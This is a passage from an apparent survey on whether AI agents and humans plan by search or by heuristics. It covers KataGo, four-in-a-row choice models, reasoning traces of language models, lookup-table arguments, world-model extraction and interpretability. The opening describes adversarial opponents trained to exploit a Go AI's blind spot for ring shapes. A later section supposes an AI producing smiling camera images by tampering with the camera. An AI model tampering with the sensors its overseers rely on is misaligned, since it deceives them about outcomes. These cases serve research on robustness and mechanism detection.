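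The ring is a distractor because it looks like a safe group. KataGo's network selects the moves the search explores and evaluates the resulting positions. If the network evaluates rings as safe, it repeats the mistake throughout the search tree, and the search can correct it only by reaching positions where the danger is obvious. This explains why more search helps, but slowly.

Training on examples of the attack hasn't solved the problem. KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, and the original opponent then rarely won. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained a new opponent that used a larger ring. The new opponent won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo. KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move in these games, about a thousand times as many as it needs for superhuman play. A program with a transformer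 in place of KataGo's usual type of network was also vulnerable.

A program that examines ten million positions per move can still fall for a lookalike, so falling for one doesn't prove that a system doesn't search. A better test would vary how many moves pass before the lookalike's flaw becomes obvious, and how much computation the system gets. In Go, the lookalikes could be rings of stones that the opponent can capture in 3, 10 or 30 moves. A system that searches should stop falling for the ring once its search reaches the capture, and extra computation should let it do so from further away. A network that judges only by the look of the position should fall for the ring at all three distances, unless its training included rings close to capture.

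## Fitting search and no-search models to an agent's choices

Counting wins or solved levels ignores most of what an agent does. Two agents with the same success rate can make different mistakes, which may show how each one chooses. To use all of the agent's moves, researchers write each account of how it chooses as a choice model, a formula that gives every available move a probability. They fit the model's free parameters to some of the moves, then check how much probability the model gives to the rest. They again compare the models by likelihood ratio, but over hundreds or thousands of moves.

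Much of this work uses the game four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four pieces in a line, in any direction, wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, far too many to memorize, but its rules are simple enough to model.

### One position, two predictions

Both kinds of choice model start with a heuristic value function, h, which scores a position by counting patterns on the board. It multiplies each count by a weight and subtracts the opponent's total from the agent's. A myopic model applies h to the position right after each candidate move and goes no further. A search model builds a tree of continuations, applies h at the ends of the branches, and passes the values back by the minimax rule:

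- at the end of a branch, V(s) = h(s);
- where the agent moves next, V(s) is the highest value among the positions that can follow;
- where the opponent moves next, V(s) is the lowest.

A softmax then turns the values of the candidate moves into probabilities:

P(move i) = exp(V_i) / Σ_j exp(V_j).

A move worth one point more than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely.

Suppose the opponent has pieces on the first three squares of the bottom row, and the agent has pieces on the sixth and seventh squares of the top row. On its turn, the agent can attack by taking the eighth square of the top row or block by taking the fourth square of the bottom row. Let h give one point for every line of four squares that holds three of a player's pieces and one empty square, and let a lost game be worth −10.

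The attack creates two such groups, because the row of three is open at both ends. It leaves the opponent with one. The block leaves neither player with any. But if the agent attacks, the opponent completes the bottom row and wins.

| Move | Immediate value | Value after the best reply | Myopic model | Search model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 2 − 1 = 1 | −10 | 73% | 0.005% |
| Block | 0 | 0 | 27% | 99.995% |

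Blocking would favor the search model by 3.7 to 1, while attacking would favor the myopic model by about 16,000 to 1. Researchers often add a small chance of a random move to the models so that one careless move doesn't decide the comparison. Without the opponent's three pieces, both models would favor the attack, and the agent's choice would do little to distinguish them.

A small change to the value function can make the models agree here too. The opponent moves next, so its threat is more urgent than the agent's. If the myopic model gives that threat a weight of 3, the attack is worth 2 − 3 = −1, and the model now gives the block a probability of 73%. It favors the same move as a search would, but without evaluating any replies.

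### Planning depth in people

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) fitted a search model to people's moves in this game. The model repeatedly extends the line of play it currently rates best and drops moves it rates much worse than the alternatives. It also ignores some patterns at random to represent lapses of attention. The researchers defined planning depth as the average length of the line the model finally rates best, counting each player's turns separately.

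For 40 people who played one another, the model's top prediction matched 40.8% of the moves held back from fitting. The researchers compared the model with 22 alternatives, including one without a tree, and found that predicting people's choices well required tree search. The inferred planning depth was usually between four and six turns. In a separate group of 30 people, depth rose by about a quarter of a turn per session over five sessions. The players' ratings rose by about 90 points, of which the researchers attributed 36 to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses. Depth also grew with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile app.

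The researchers also tested the model on data they had not used to fit it. The size of its search tree correlated with how long people took to move (0.35 on average), and the squares it examined resembled those people looked at (0.54). When players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, the inferred search depth rose with the time allowed. These results are better evidence of search than the moves alone, because a good list of patterns would not obviously predict where people look or how long they think.

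The link between search depth and playing strength held in every version of the model that had a measure of depth, but the absolute depth is less certain. The model often keeps searching after its choice has settled, and a version that stops earlier gives lower depths. We can't tell from moves alone when people stop searching.

A search model that beats its own no-search version may still predict less accurately than a different model without a programmed search. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, trained a feedforward network on millions of games from the app. It predicted 41.7% of people's moves in new games, compared with 34.9% for the search model. So the best predictor of an agent's choices need not use the same mechanism as the agent. The result doesn't show that people play without searching, since the network might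 have learned some look-ahead of its own, as Leela did.

The network also revealed a flaw in the search model, which sometimes dropped a necessary block before examining it because an attack elsewhere scored much higher. Adding a weight on immediate threats closed about a tenth of the gap in fit.

Ordinary chess moves can reveal little about whether a player searches. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) used agents' moves to infer how much computation each agent uses. Their method almost perfectly recovered the limits of simulated maze agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, but those agents ran exactly the kind of search that the method assumed. On human chess games, a network that imitated people's moves without a tree search predicted 42.1% of moves, and adding a search with inferred budgets raised this only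 to 44.2%. The inferred budgets did increase with players' ratings and with the time available, as expected if people search.

### Trees in the reasoning of language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they move, so researchers can read which sequences of moves the models considered instead of inferring them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, held a four-in-a-row tournament among 27 models. Complete reasoning was available for 14 of them, which yielded 9,696 traces. The researchers used GPT-5 to convert each trace into a tree of the moves the model had explicitly considered. A person also transcribed 140 of the traces, and 75% of GPT-5's trees matched the person's exactly. The others typically differed by a single move.

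The deepest line in a tree averaged 1.78 plies (a ply is one player's turn), and the averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Models that considered more first moves won more games. Once the researchers accounted for that, depth made no detectable difference. The trees are shallower than the four to six turns inferred for people, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures come from different methods.

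They then fitted four choice models to 13 of the language models. The full-tree model passed values back through the whole written tree. The myopic model considered the same first moves but ignored everything after them. A third model mixed the two:

V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × (value passed back from the next positions),

where γ = 0 gives the myopic model and γ = 1 the full-tree model. The fourth ignored the written tree and scored every legal move.

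The myopic model fitted better than the full-tree model for all 13, and γ came out close to zero. Only the myopic model predicted the move correctly on 1,236 turns, and only the full-tree model did on 512, or 29% of the turns on which just one model was right. The deeper lines made predictions worse overall, but these totals don't rule out that they mattered on some turns.

People also choose this way when a game is new to them. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, almost all unfamiliar to them. A model that looks only one move ahead generally captured how they played. It also explained 81% of the variation in their judgments of how each game would turn out, compared with 65% for a model that searches about five moves deep. How unusual the language models' myopia looks therefore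 depends on whether we compare them with beginners or practiced players.

### Removing paragraphs of reasoning

A good fit doesn't show that the written reasoning caused the move, so Chen and colleagues edited the reasoning of three language models and had each choose again. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision. They then deleted everything about the chosen move, or about the rejected move discussed at greatest length, and put parts of it back.

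| What the edited reasoning left out | Moves that changed, by language model |
|---|---|
| Final decision | 0.0–2.1% |
| Final decision and all discussion of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, after restoring paragraphs that simulate only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, after also restoring deeper paragraphs | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |
| Final decision and all discussion of a rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |

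The reasoning clearly influences the choice. But when all discussion of the chosen move was removed, the language models still picked that move on 40% to 68% of turns, so the board and the remaining text were often enough to produce the same choice.

Chen and colleagues conclude that deeper lines have a negligible effect. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that the deeper paragraphs were unnecessary once the shallow ones were present. The deeper paragraphs may still have mattered when the model first wrote its verdict on a move. For example, a language model might examine several replies and then write that the move looks strong. If that verdict named no later moves, it was restored with the shallow paragraphs, even though it reflected the deeper analysis. A stricter test would leave out the verdicts, or change a deep line so that a winning reply for the opponent becomes harmless,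 and check whether the choice changes.

### Choice models that imitate one another

Researchers test this kind of comparison with a model recovery check. They simulate choices from each model, fit all the models to each set of simulated choices, and count how often the model that generated the choices fits best. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* recommends simulating with parameters close to those fitted to the real data, because models that are easy to distinguish when choices are consistent can become indistinguishable when choices are noisy.

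The guide's example compares five models of how someone chooses between two options that pay off at different rates. With noisy choices, the most complex model was the best fit to only 30% of the data simulated from it, but when it did fit best, it had generated the data 97% of the time. The simplest model was always the best fit to its own data, but it was also the best fit to much of the other models' data. As a result, when it fit best, there was only a 54% chance that it had generated the data.

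Chen and colleagues ran this check with the trees from each of the 13 language models. They recovered the full-tree model for all 13 and the myopic model for 12. The exception was Kimi-K2-Instruct, which had only 211 usable turns. So the myopic result is unlikely to be an accident of the fitting procedure, if one of the two models is roughly right.

Recovery checks can't show that the right model is missing from the comparison. In the two-step task, Akam and colleagues also simulated a fixed-rule agent that keeps a running estimate of which room gives more reward. A planning model fitted this agent's choices better than either standard model without planning, so a comparison limited to those three would have wrongly identified the agent as a planner.

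The language models might likewise use their deeper lines in a way that none of the four choice models describes. For example, a language model might reject a move only when a line ends in an obvious loss and otherwise ignore what follows. The written trees are also incomplete, and minimax treats the replies in them as the only ones possible. If a trace includes the opponent's reply to one move but not to another, the full-tree model scores the first move with an extra opposing piece on the board. This could lower the scores of the moves that the language model examined most closely, which may well be the ones it prefers.

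The result also depends on the value function. Chen and colleagues took theirs from studies of people, so they repeated the analysis with a more general one that counts every mix of the two players' pieces in a line of four. The myopic model again fitted better for all 13. But γ was zero for only 10 of them. For the other three it was 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44, so "myopic" is too strong a word for at least the last. In the original analysis, language models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats also won more games. As the worked position shows, such a weight can substitute for looking one reply ahead.

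None of these fits shows what happens within a forward pass. The myopic model takes the value of each first move as given, but a language model might compute that value by looking ahead internally, without writing the steps down. The star graphs showed that some language models can trace several steps this way.

### Positions that would separate the models

Most turns in ordinary games do little to distinguish the two kinds of model, so experimenters should choose the positions themselves. Van Opheusden and colleagues looked for positions where the predictions of their models with and without a tree differed most, averaged over 200 sets of fitted parameters. In one, the no-tree model's preferred move loses and the tree model's draws, but seeing this requires following a forced sequence of ten moves. For another experiment, they picked positions where a player's choice would give the most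 information about the model's parameters. Experimenters can also control how far ahead a problem requires people to plan. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* grouped problems by the minimum depth they required, from one to eight. In each group, the planner with that depth best matched people's first attempts.

In four-in-a-row, the value function should score the two candidate moves equally. Suppose the opponent has three lines that each contain two of its pieces and two empty squares, and two of these lines cross at an empty square. If the opponent plays there, it makes two threes at once, and the agent can block only one of them. Blocking one of the crossing lines first is safe, but blocking the separate line loses. Either move leaves the opponent with two such lines, and the experimenter can match all the other patterns and the distances from the center.

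The myopic model then assigns each move a probability of 50%, whatever its weights, while a search four plies deep finds the safe move. If the agent chose safely in 32 of 40 such positions, the likelihood ratio would be about 2,200 to 1 in favor of a search model that gave the safe move a probability of 80%. An agent might instead have learned to recognize crossing lines, so in some positions the danger should come after a longer series of forced moves.

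With language models, the most informative turns would be those where the written reasoning includes the opponent's winning reply. A model that writes down that reply and still plays the losing move is not acting on its own look-ahead. If the model plays a safe move instead, experimenters could give it the same position with written reasoning switched off to see whether it needed the text to find that move.

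## Why matching behavior can leave the mechanism open

Well-chosen positions can separate two particular choice models, but other systems will make the same choices in all of those positions. A behavioral equivalence class is the set of all systems that respond identically to every test in a given collection. If T is the collection and A(t) is system A's response to test t, then A and B belong to the same class when

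A(t) = B(t) for every t in T.

A response can be a success or failure, or include every move and the time each one took. For systems that choose partly at random, A(t) gives the probability of each response.

Suppose an experimenter compares the search program for mazes, the wall-follower, and a table that lists the search program's route through each of 1,000 training mazes. If the tests record only whether the agent gets out of those mazes, they can't distinguish the three, so all three are in one class. Recording every step puts the wall-follower in a different class, because it walks into dead ends. Testing on a new maze rules out the table, which has no entry for it, but not a larger table that includes the new route. More tests can split a class but never merge two, because systems that differed on an earlier test still differ on it. Ten tests with three possible answers each define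 at most 3^10, or 59,049, classes. Each class contains infinitely many programs, since programs that give the same answers on all ten tests can do anything on other problems.

### A lookup table for every finite set of tests

Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, studied machines with a finite number of internal states that an experimenter can observe only through their inputs and outputs. He proved that for any such machine and any experiment on it, some other machine would give the same results in that experiment but different results in another. This holds even if the experimenter can test several identical copies of the machine. Every experiment ends, and a second machine could behave like the first until then and differently afterwards.

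Experiments can also destroy the information they are meant to find. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* describes another of Moore's theorems, which concerns a machine whose states can be told apart two at a time, each pair by a suitable experiment, although no single experiment can determine the starting state. Such a machine needs only four states. If the first input is 0, states 1 and 3 both lead to the same state, and if it is 1, states 1 and 2 do. In each case, the experimenter can no longer tell which of those two states the machine started in. This is a serious problem with people and animals, which remember earlier tests, but researchers can copy a trained network and start each test from the same internal state.

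Moore's first theorem is about machines that differ in some behavior the experiment missed, but a machine could also mislead when its behavior is right everywhere. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that would reply sensibly to anything, and concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster." Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour, keeping only those where one party's replies make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that start with it, picks one at random, and prints the next sentence.

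One version stores the conversations as a branching tree, and Block calls it a tree-searcher. It only finds the branch that matches the conversation so far and never compares predicted outcomes, so it doesn't search in the sense used here.

Block's argument was about intelligence, but a similar one applies to search:

1. Every test ends after a limited number of steps, and at each step the agent receives one of a finite number of inputs.
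2. The tests can therefore produce only a finite number of input sequences.
3. Someone can run a search program on every sequence and write down its responses.
4. A table of those responses matches the search program on every test.
5. The table retrieves its responses without comparing possible futures.

The table and the search program are then in the same class, so these tests cannot show which one the experimenter has.

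Block argues that the first premise holds even for an agent that sees and hears a continuous world. He reasons that sense organs can't register infinitely small differences, so rounding the inputs finely enough would not affect behavior. The premise also holds for neural networks, because computers store numbers with limited precision.

The table's entries came from a search, but this doesn't undermine the fifth premise, because that search took place earlier, in a different system. Block gives a similar example in which Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other, and relays each grandmaster's moves to the other. His games are brilliant, but he does no thinking about chess. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, rather than its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.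 Even if that is right, the argument doesn't carry over to search, which is an internal process by definition.

The psychologist John Anderson made a related argument in 1978, during a debate over whether people store mental images as pictures or as descriptions. Suppose that in one theory, people rotate a stored picture. In a rival theory, they could store a description, convert it to a picture, rotate the picture, and convert it back. If each description corresponds to exactly one picture, both theories predict the same responses. An experiment can therefore test a representation only together with the process that uses it.

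This kind of mimicry threatens claims about search less than the lookup table does. By Anderson's argument, it is hard to tell from behavior whether a maze agent stores a map or a list of turns. But if the original process compares several plans, a mimic that translates back and forth also compares them, in another format.

### The size of the table

The argument shows that every finite set of tests has a matching table, but not that a single table passes every set. If someone has to finish the table before the experimenter picks the problems, the table fails on the first problem it lacks.

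Block wanted to refute a definition of intelligence, so his machine only had to be possible in principle. His list would be far too long to write. If an hour-long conversation has 10,000 keystrokes, and an average of just two continuations make sense at each one, the list contains about 10^3,010 conversations.

A similar count works for star graphs. A star graph with three branches of three nodes each has ten nodes, including the center. If their names are drawn from 100 symbols, there are 100 × 99 × … × 91 ways to name them, or about 6.3 × 10^19. Swapping branches leaves the graph unchanged, so we divide by 6, and any of the three branch ends can be the target, so we multiply by 3. That makes about 3.1 × 10^19 different problems, before counting the different orders in which the edges can be listed.

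Xu and colleagues' small transformer had 1.6 million parameters, which at 32 bits each can hold about 5 × 10^7 bits. Storing a choice among three options takes about 1.6 bits, so a full table of answers would need 5 × 10^19 bits, a trillion times what the network can store. If the network used every parameter for storage, it could hold the answers to about 32 million problems, and a new random graph would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of being among them. But the answers to 100,000 training graphs would take only about 160,000 bits, so a network of this size has ample room to memorize its training set.

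Success on new graphs therefore rules out a full table, but not compact rules that don't search. For example, tracing the path back from the target takes only a few lines of code and works for any names. The count shows that the network must exploit some regularity in the problems, but a search program and a compact rule can exploit the same regularity.

### What limits on time and computation add

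When experimenters count response times as part of the behavior, the classes of programs with matching behavior get smaller. A program that compares every sequence of turns, one at a time, slows down sharply as junctions are added, whereas the wall-follower takes the same time for every step. A table could mimic this slowdown by storing a delay with each entry, but a network would not be expected to learn such delays unless training rewarded them. Timing can therefore help rule out alternative mechanisms that training might actually produce. It reveals little about a single forward pass, though, because the network runs the same layers however hard the problem is.

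Limits on computation can rule out some kinds of search, as well as lookup tables. If a system reliably finds the exit but doesn't have enough time to compare every sequence of turns, it isn't searching exhaustively, though it could still be using A*. Likewise, a transformer that solves graph problems whose depth far exceeds its number of layers must do more than follow one edge per layer.

Once these limits exclude large tables and exhaustive search, efficient searchers and compact rules remain, and these are the hardest to tell apart.

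### Small habits that look like planning

The two-step task shows how compact such an imitation can be. The agent chooses between two options, each of which usually leads to a different room, and the better room changes from time to time. Akam and colleagues described two agents that imitate planning in this task without predicting where their choices lead. One treats the previous trial as a cue. It distinguishes four situations (reward or no reward, in room A or room B) and learns a value for each option in each situation. Storing these eight numbers is enough for it to learn the fixed rule that the standard analysis mistakes for planning.

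The other agent keeps an estimate of which room is currently better. Suppose the better room pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the agent starts out undecided. After a reward in a, the probability that a is better is 80%. If the agent then gets no reward in b, the probability rises to

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 94%.

The agent also allows for a small chance that the rooms have switched since the last trial. It follows a fixed rule of usually choosing whichever of A and B is probably better. Its description of its situation is richer than a simple habit's, but it doesn't use that description to compare the consequences of its options.

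Akam and colleagues tried an analysis that measures how each trial affects choices several trials later. In a planner, the effect fades gradually. The agent that uses the last trial as a cue responds only to that trial, so the analysis distinguishes it from a planner. In the agent with the running estimate, the effect fades much as it does in a planner, so only fitting models to its choices distinguished the two.

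Success rates didn't help identify the planner either. With its settings tuned for the simplified task, the planner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials, compared with 59.4% for an agent that just repeats rewarded choices. The agent with the running estimate did about as well as the planner. In the original, noisier version of the task, even the agent that repeats rewarded choices did as well as the planner (55.8% and 55.7%).

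These agents are more troubling than Block's machine because they need almost no memory and collect more reward than agents with simpler habits. Long training could well produce them. The version of the task that occasionally reverses where the options lead can distinguish them from agents that search.

### States that behavior can reveal

Behavior can't uniquely identify a mechanism, but it can show which distinctions a system must be making. If an agent consistently acts differently after two histories that end with the same view of the world, it must have stored something that differs between them.

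In the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, two histories count as leading to the same state exactly when the same continuations are valid after both. This gives the smallest number of states a machine needs to get every continuation right. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) based two tests on this theorem in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. The first gives a network two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether it allows the same continuations after both. The second gives it two histories that lead to different states and checks whether it recognizes the continuations that are valid after only one of them.

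These continuations may have to be long. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states. If tested one move at a time, this program would appear to track the state of the game.

The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. One transformer learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. Both had to give directions between pairs of places that had not occurred together in training. The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing the transformer's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination.

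| Measure | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Same continuations after histories that lead to the same state | 10% | 50% |
| Recognizes continuations that separate different states | 20% | 100% |
| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |
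| Valid routes with detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 74% |

Without detours, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible, but its success rate was only 69% when detours replaced 1% of turns. Its training sequences averaged about 41 tokens, or roughly 38 turns after subtracting the start, destination and end marker. At that detour rate, a 38-turn route has a 68% chance (0.99^38) of containing no detour. If the test routes were about as long, the network failed nearly every time a detour occurred.

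This is good evidence that the network doesn't search an accurate map from its current position, but it could still be searching a bad map. The second network's success doesn't show that it searches, since a rule that picks legal streets leading roughly toward the destination might also recover from detours. The second network's map wasn't fully coherent either. The network told different states apart almost perfectly, but half the time it treated the same state differently depending on how it had got there.

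Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello, where a network trained on made-up games recovered almost perfectly from forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Training on unusual situations seems to help a network keep track of states, as training on random walks did in Manhattan.

### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

Behavior can also reveal what an agent has learned about the results of its actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that one can reconstruct an environment's transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in one state leads to another state, by querying a sufficiently capable agent.

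Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.8. An experimenter asks an agent to press either a red or a blue button and then pull the lever 100 times. If it pressed red, it meets the goal when the door opens at most k times, and if it pressed blue, when the door opens more than k times. A capable agent presses blue when k is 50 and red when k is 95. It will switch when k is close to 80, so the experimenter can estimate the probability just by varying k and watching which button the agent presses first.

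The theorem makes several assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its probabilities don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and doesn't choose at random. It must also be competent at all goals with up to n subgoals, meaning that its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

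|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06. If the agent is half as successful as the best possible one, the limit rises only to 0.08. Longer goals lower this limit, so even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

The agent must be competent over several steps, because Richens and colleagues also proved that if it only has to reach goals with its next action, we may learn nothing about the probabilities from its choices. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless, but the method's average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

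Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully observe, provided that δ is below 1/2. An agent with a higher failure rate could choose between the two buttons by flipping a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. For deterministic agents, goals that offer a choice between just two sequences of subgoals are enough, and the error then shrinks as log n / n, faster than 1/√n.

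### Why a model does not imply search

Richens and colleagues say explicitly that these theorems show only that a capable agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model for planning. The extraction procedure uses only the agent's choices, so a lookup table of a planner's choices for every query in the procedure yields exactly the same probabilities as the planner. Every system in the class therefore yields the same model, including those that don't search.

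Cifuentes's proof contains a less artificial case. An optimal agent for the extraction goals can press the right button and then move at random. With unlimited time, random moves will eventually bring it back to the lever as often as necessary. The agent has to know which outcome is more likely, but it doesn't have to compare routes. Cifuentes points out that the result might no longer hold if the agent lost something by taking longer.

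An extractable model still makes search more plausible, since an agent needs a transition model to search. The number of possible goals also grows so fast with their length that a full table soon becomes impossible. As with the star graphs, this leaves compact rules as the serious alternative to search.

### Whether looking inside settles it

If behavior leaves the mechanism open, the natural next step is to examine the network itself. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether examining the network leads to a single explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so it was small enough that they could check every part.

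They first looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its output by themselves. They found 85 that did this perfectly, and could read each one as a combination of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network whose activity matched the algorithms' intermediate steps, testing each match with causal interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

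Larger networks allowed more explanations. When the researchers increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding more than about four functions didn't reduce it further. The researchers also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

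Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that if an explanation correctly predicts how the network behaves, both before and after edits, it may not matter in practice that other explanations do so too. Another is to require more of an explanation, for example that it account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or that it pass several independent kinds of test. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because a difference of one unit is a weak reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

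XOR is also an unusually easy test, because it has only four input combinations and a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The causal interventions on the Sokoban agent changed its moves in specific, predicted ways across thousands of positions, which is much less likely to happen by chance. Rival explanations that fit equally well are therefore less likely there, although nobody can check every possible explanation in a network of that size.

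Several explanations of a network can differ without affecting the conclusion about search, as long as they agree on whether the network compares alternatives. For example, two circuits may use different units to carry out the same comparison. The competing interpretations of the Sokoban agent differ in another way, because they disagree mostly about what should count as evaluating a plan.

Researchers can also compare networks without first deciding on an explanation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behavior on the task. They then check whether one network's internal activity resembles the other's as closely as it resembles that of its own variants. If so, the two networks probably work the same way.

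They tested this on networks that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy did little to distinguish their methods. On a similarity scale where 1 means that the comparison can't tell two groups of networks apart, pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged 0.01. Researchers could use the same approach to compare an unknown maze network with networks built to search and networks built to follow rules. The result would depend on how well those reference networks represented the possible methods.

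### Whether different mechanisms can always be told apart

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* asks a more general question about a single system that can produce the same output for two different reasons. For example, an AI system might predict that a camera will show smiling people because people will be happy, or because someone will tamper with the camera. The question is whether an efficient procedure can always determine which reason applies.

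Its best candidate for a hard case comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a smaller number a and checking whether a^n leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every choice of a, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because 560 is divisible by 3 − 1, 11 − 1 and 17 − 1. Someone who knew only this test could not tell 561 from a prime. Better tests exist, so this is not a true counterexample, but a training process might find the Fermat test without finding a better one.

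The post's author knew of no clear counterexample to the claim, but saw only about a 20% chance that a formal version is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. The same problem could arise for an agent that searches on some moves and follows rules on others. Investigators who understood both mechanisms would still need an efficient way to tell which one produced a given move.

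### A difference of degree

These difficulties might suggest that the distinction between search and heuristics is itself flawed. Suppose a maze agent faces ten junctions with three options each. It could compare all 59,049 complete sequences of turns. It could compare only the 243 sequences through the first five junctions, using a learned estimate of how promising each resulting position is. It could apply such an estimate to just the three possible first turns, or it could learn to choose a turn directly. Each successive design relies less on search and more on heuristics, and any boundary between the two looks arbitrary. Vendrov's remark that a perfectly efficient search no longer searches and Jenner's continuum of chess patterns support this view.

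The view is right about many real systems, but these agents still behave differently. Suppose the learned estimate rates a corridor highly, but the corridor ends in a wall four junctions ahead. The agent that compares sequences through five junctions will find the wall and choose another route, while the agent that only estimates the value of its first turn will walk into the corridor. The number of futures an agent compares, and how far ahead it looks, therefore determine which of its heuristics' mistakes it can correct.

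A simulation also has to vary the right quantity. Akam and colleagues simulated a range of simple habits for the two-step task. At one end of the range, the agent updated the value of its choice from the reward alone, and at the other, from the value of the room it had reached. None of the mixtures produced the planner's pattern in the corrected analysis, because none of them compared where the options lead.

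When an agent can use both search and heuristics, researchers can measure how many alternatives it evaluates, how far ahead it predicts, and how much its choice depends on those predictions, instead of asking only whether it searches. In Chen and colleagues' study of four-in-a-row, the parameter γ measured the last of these quantities.
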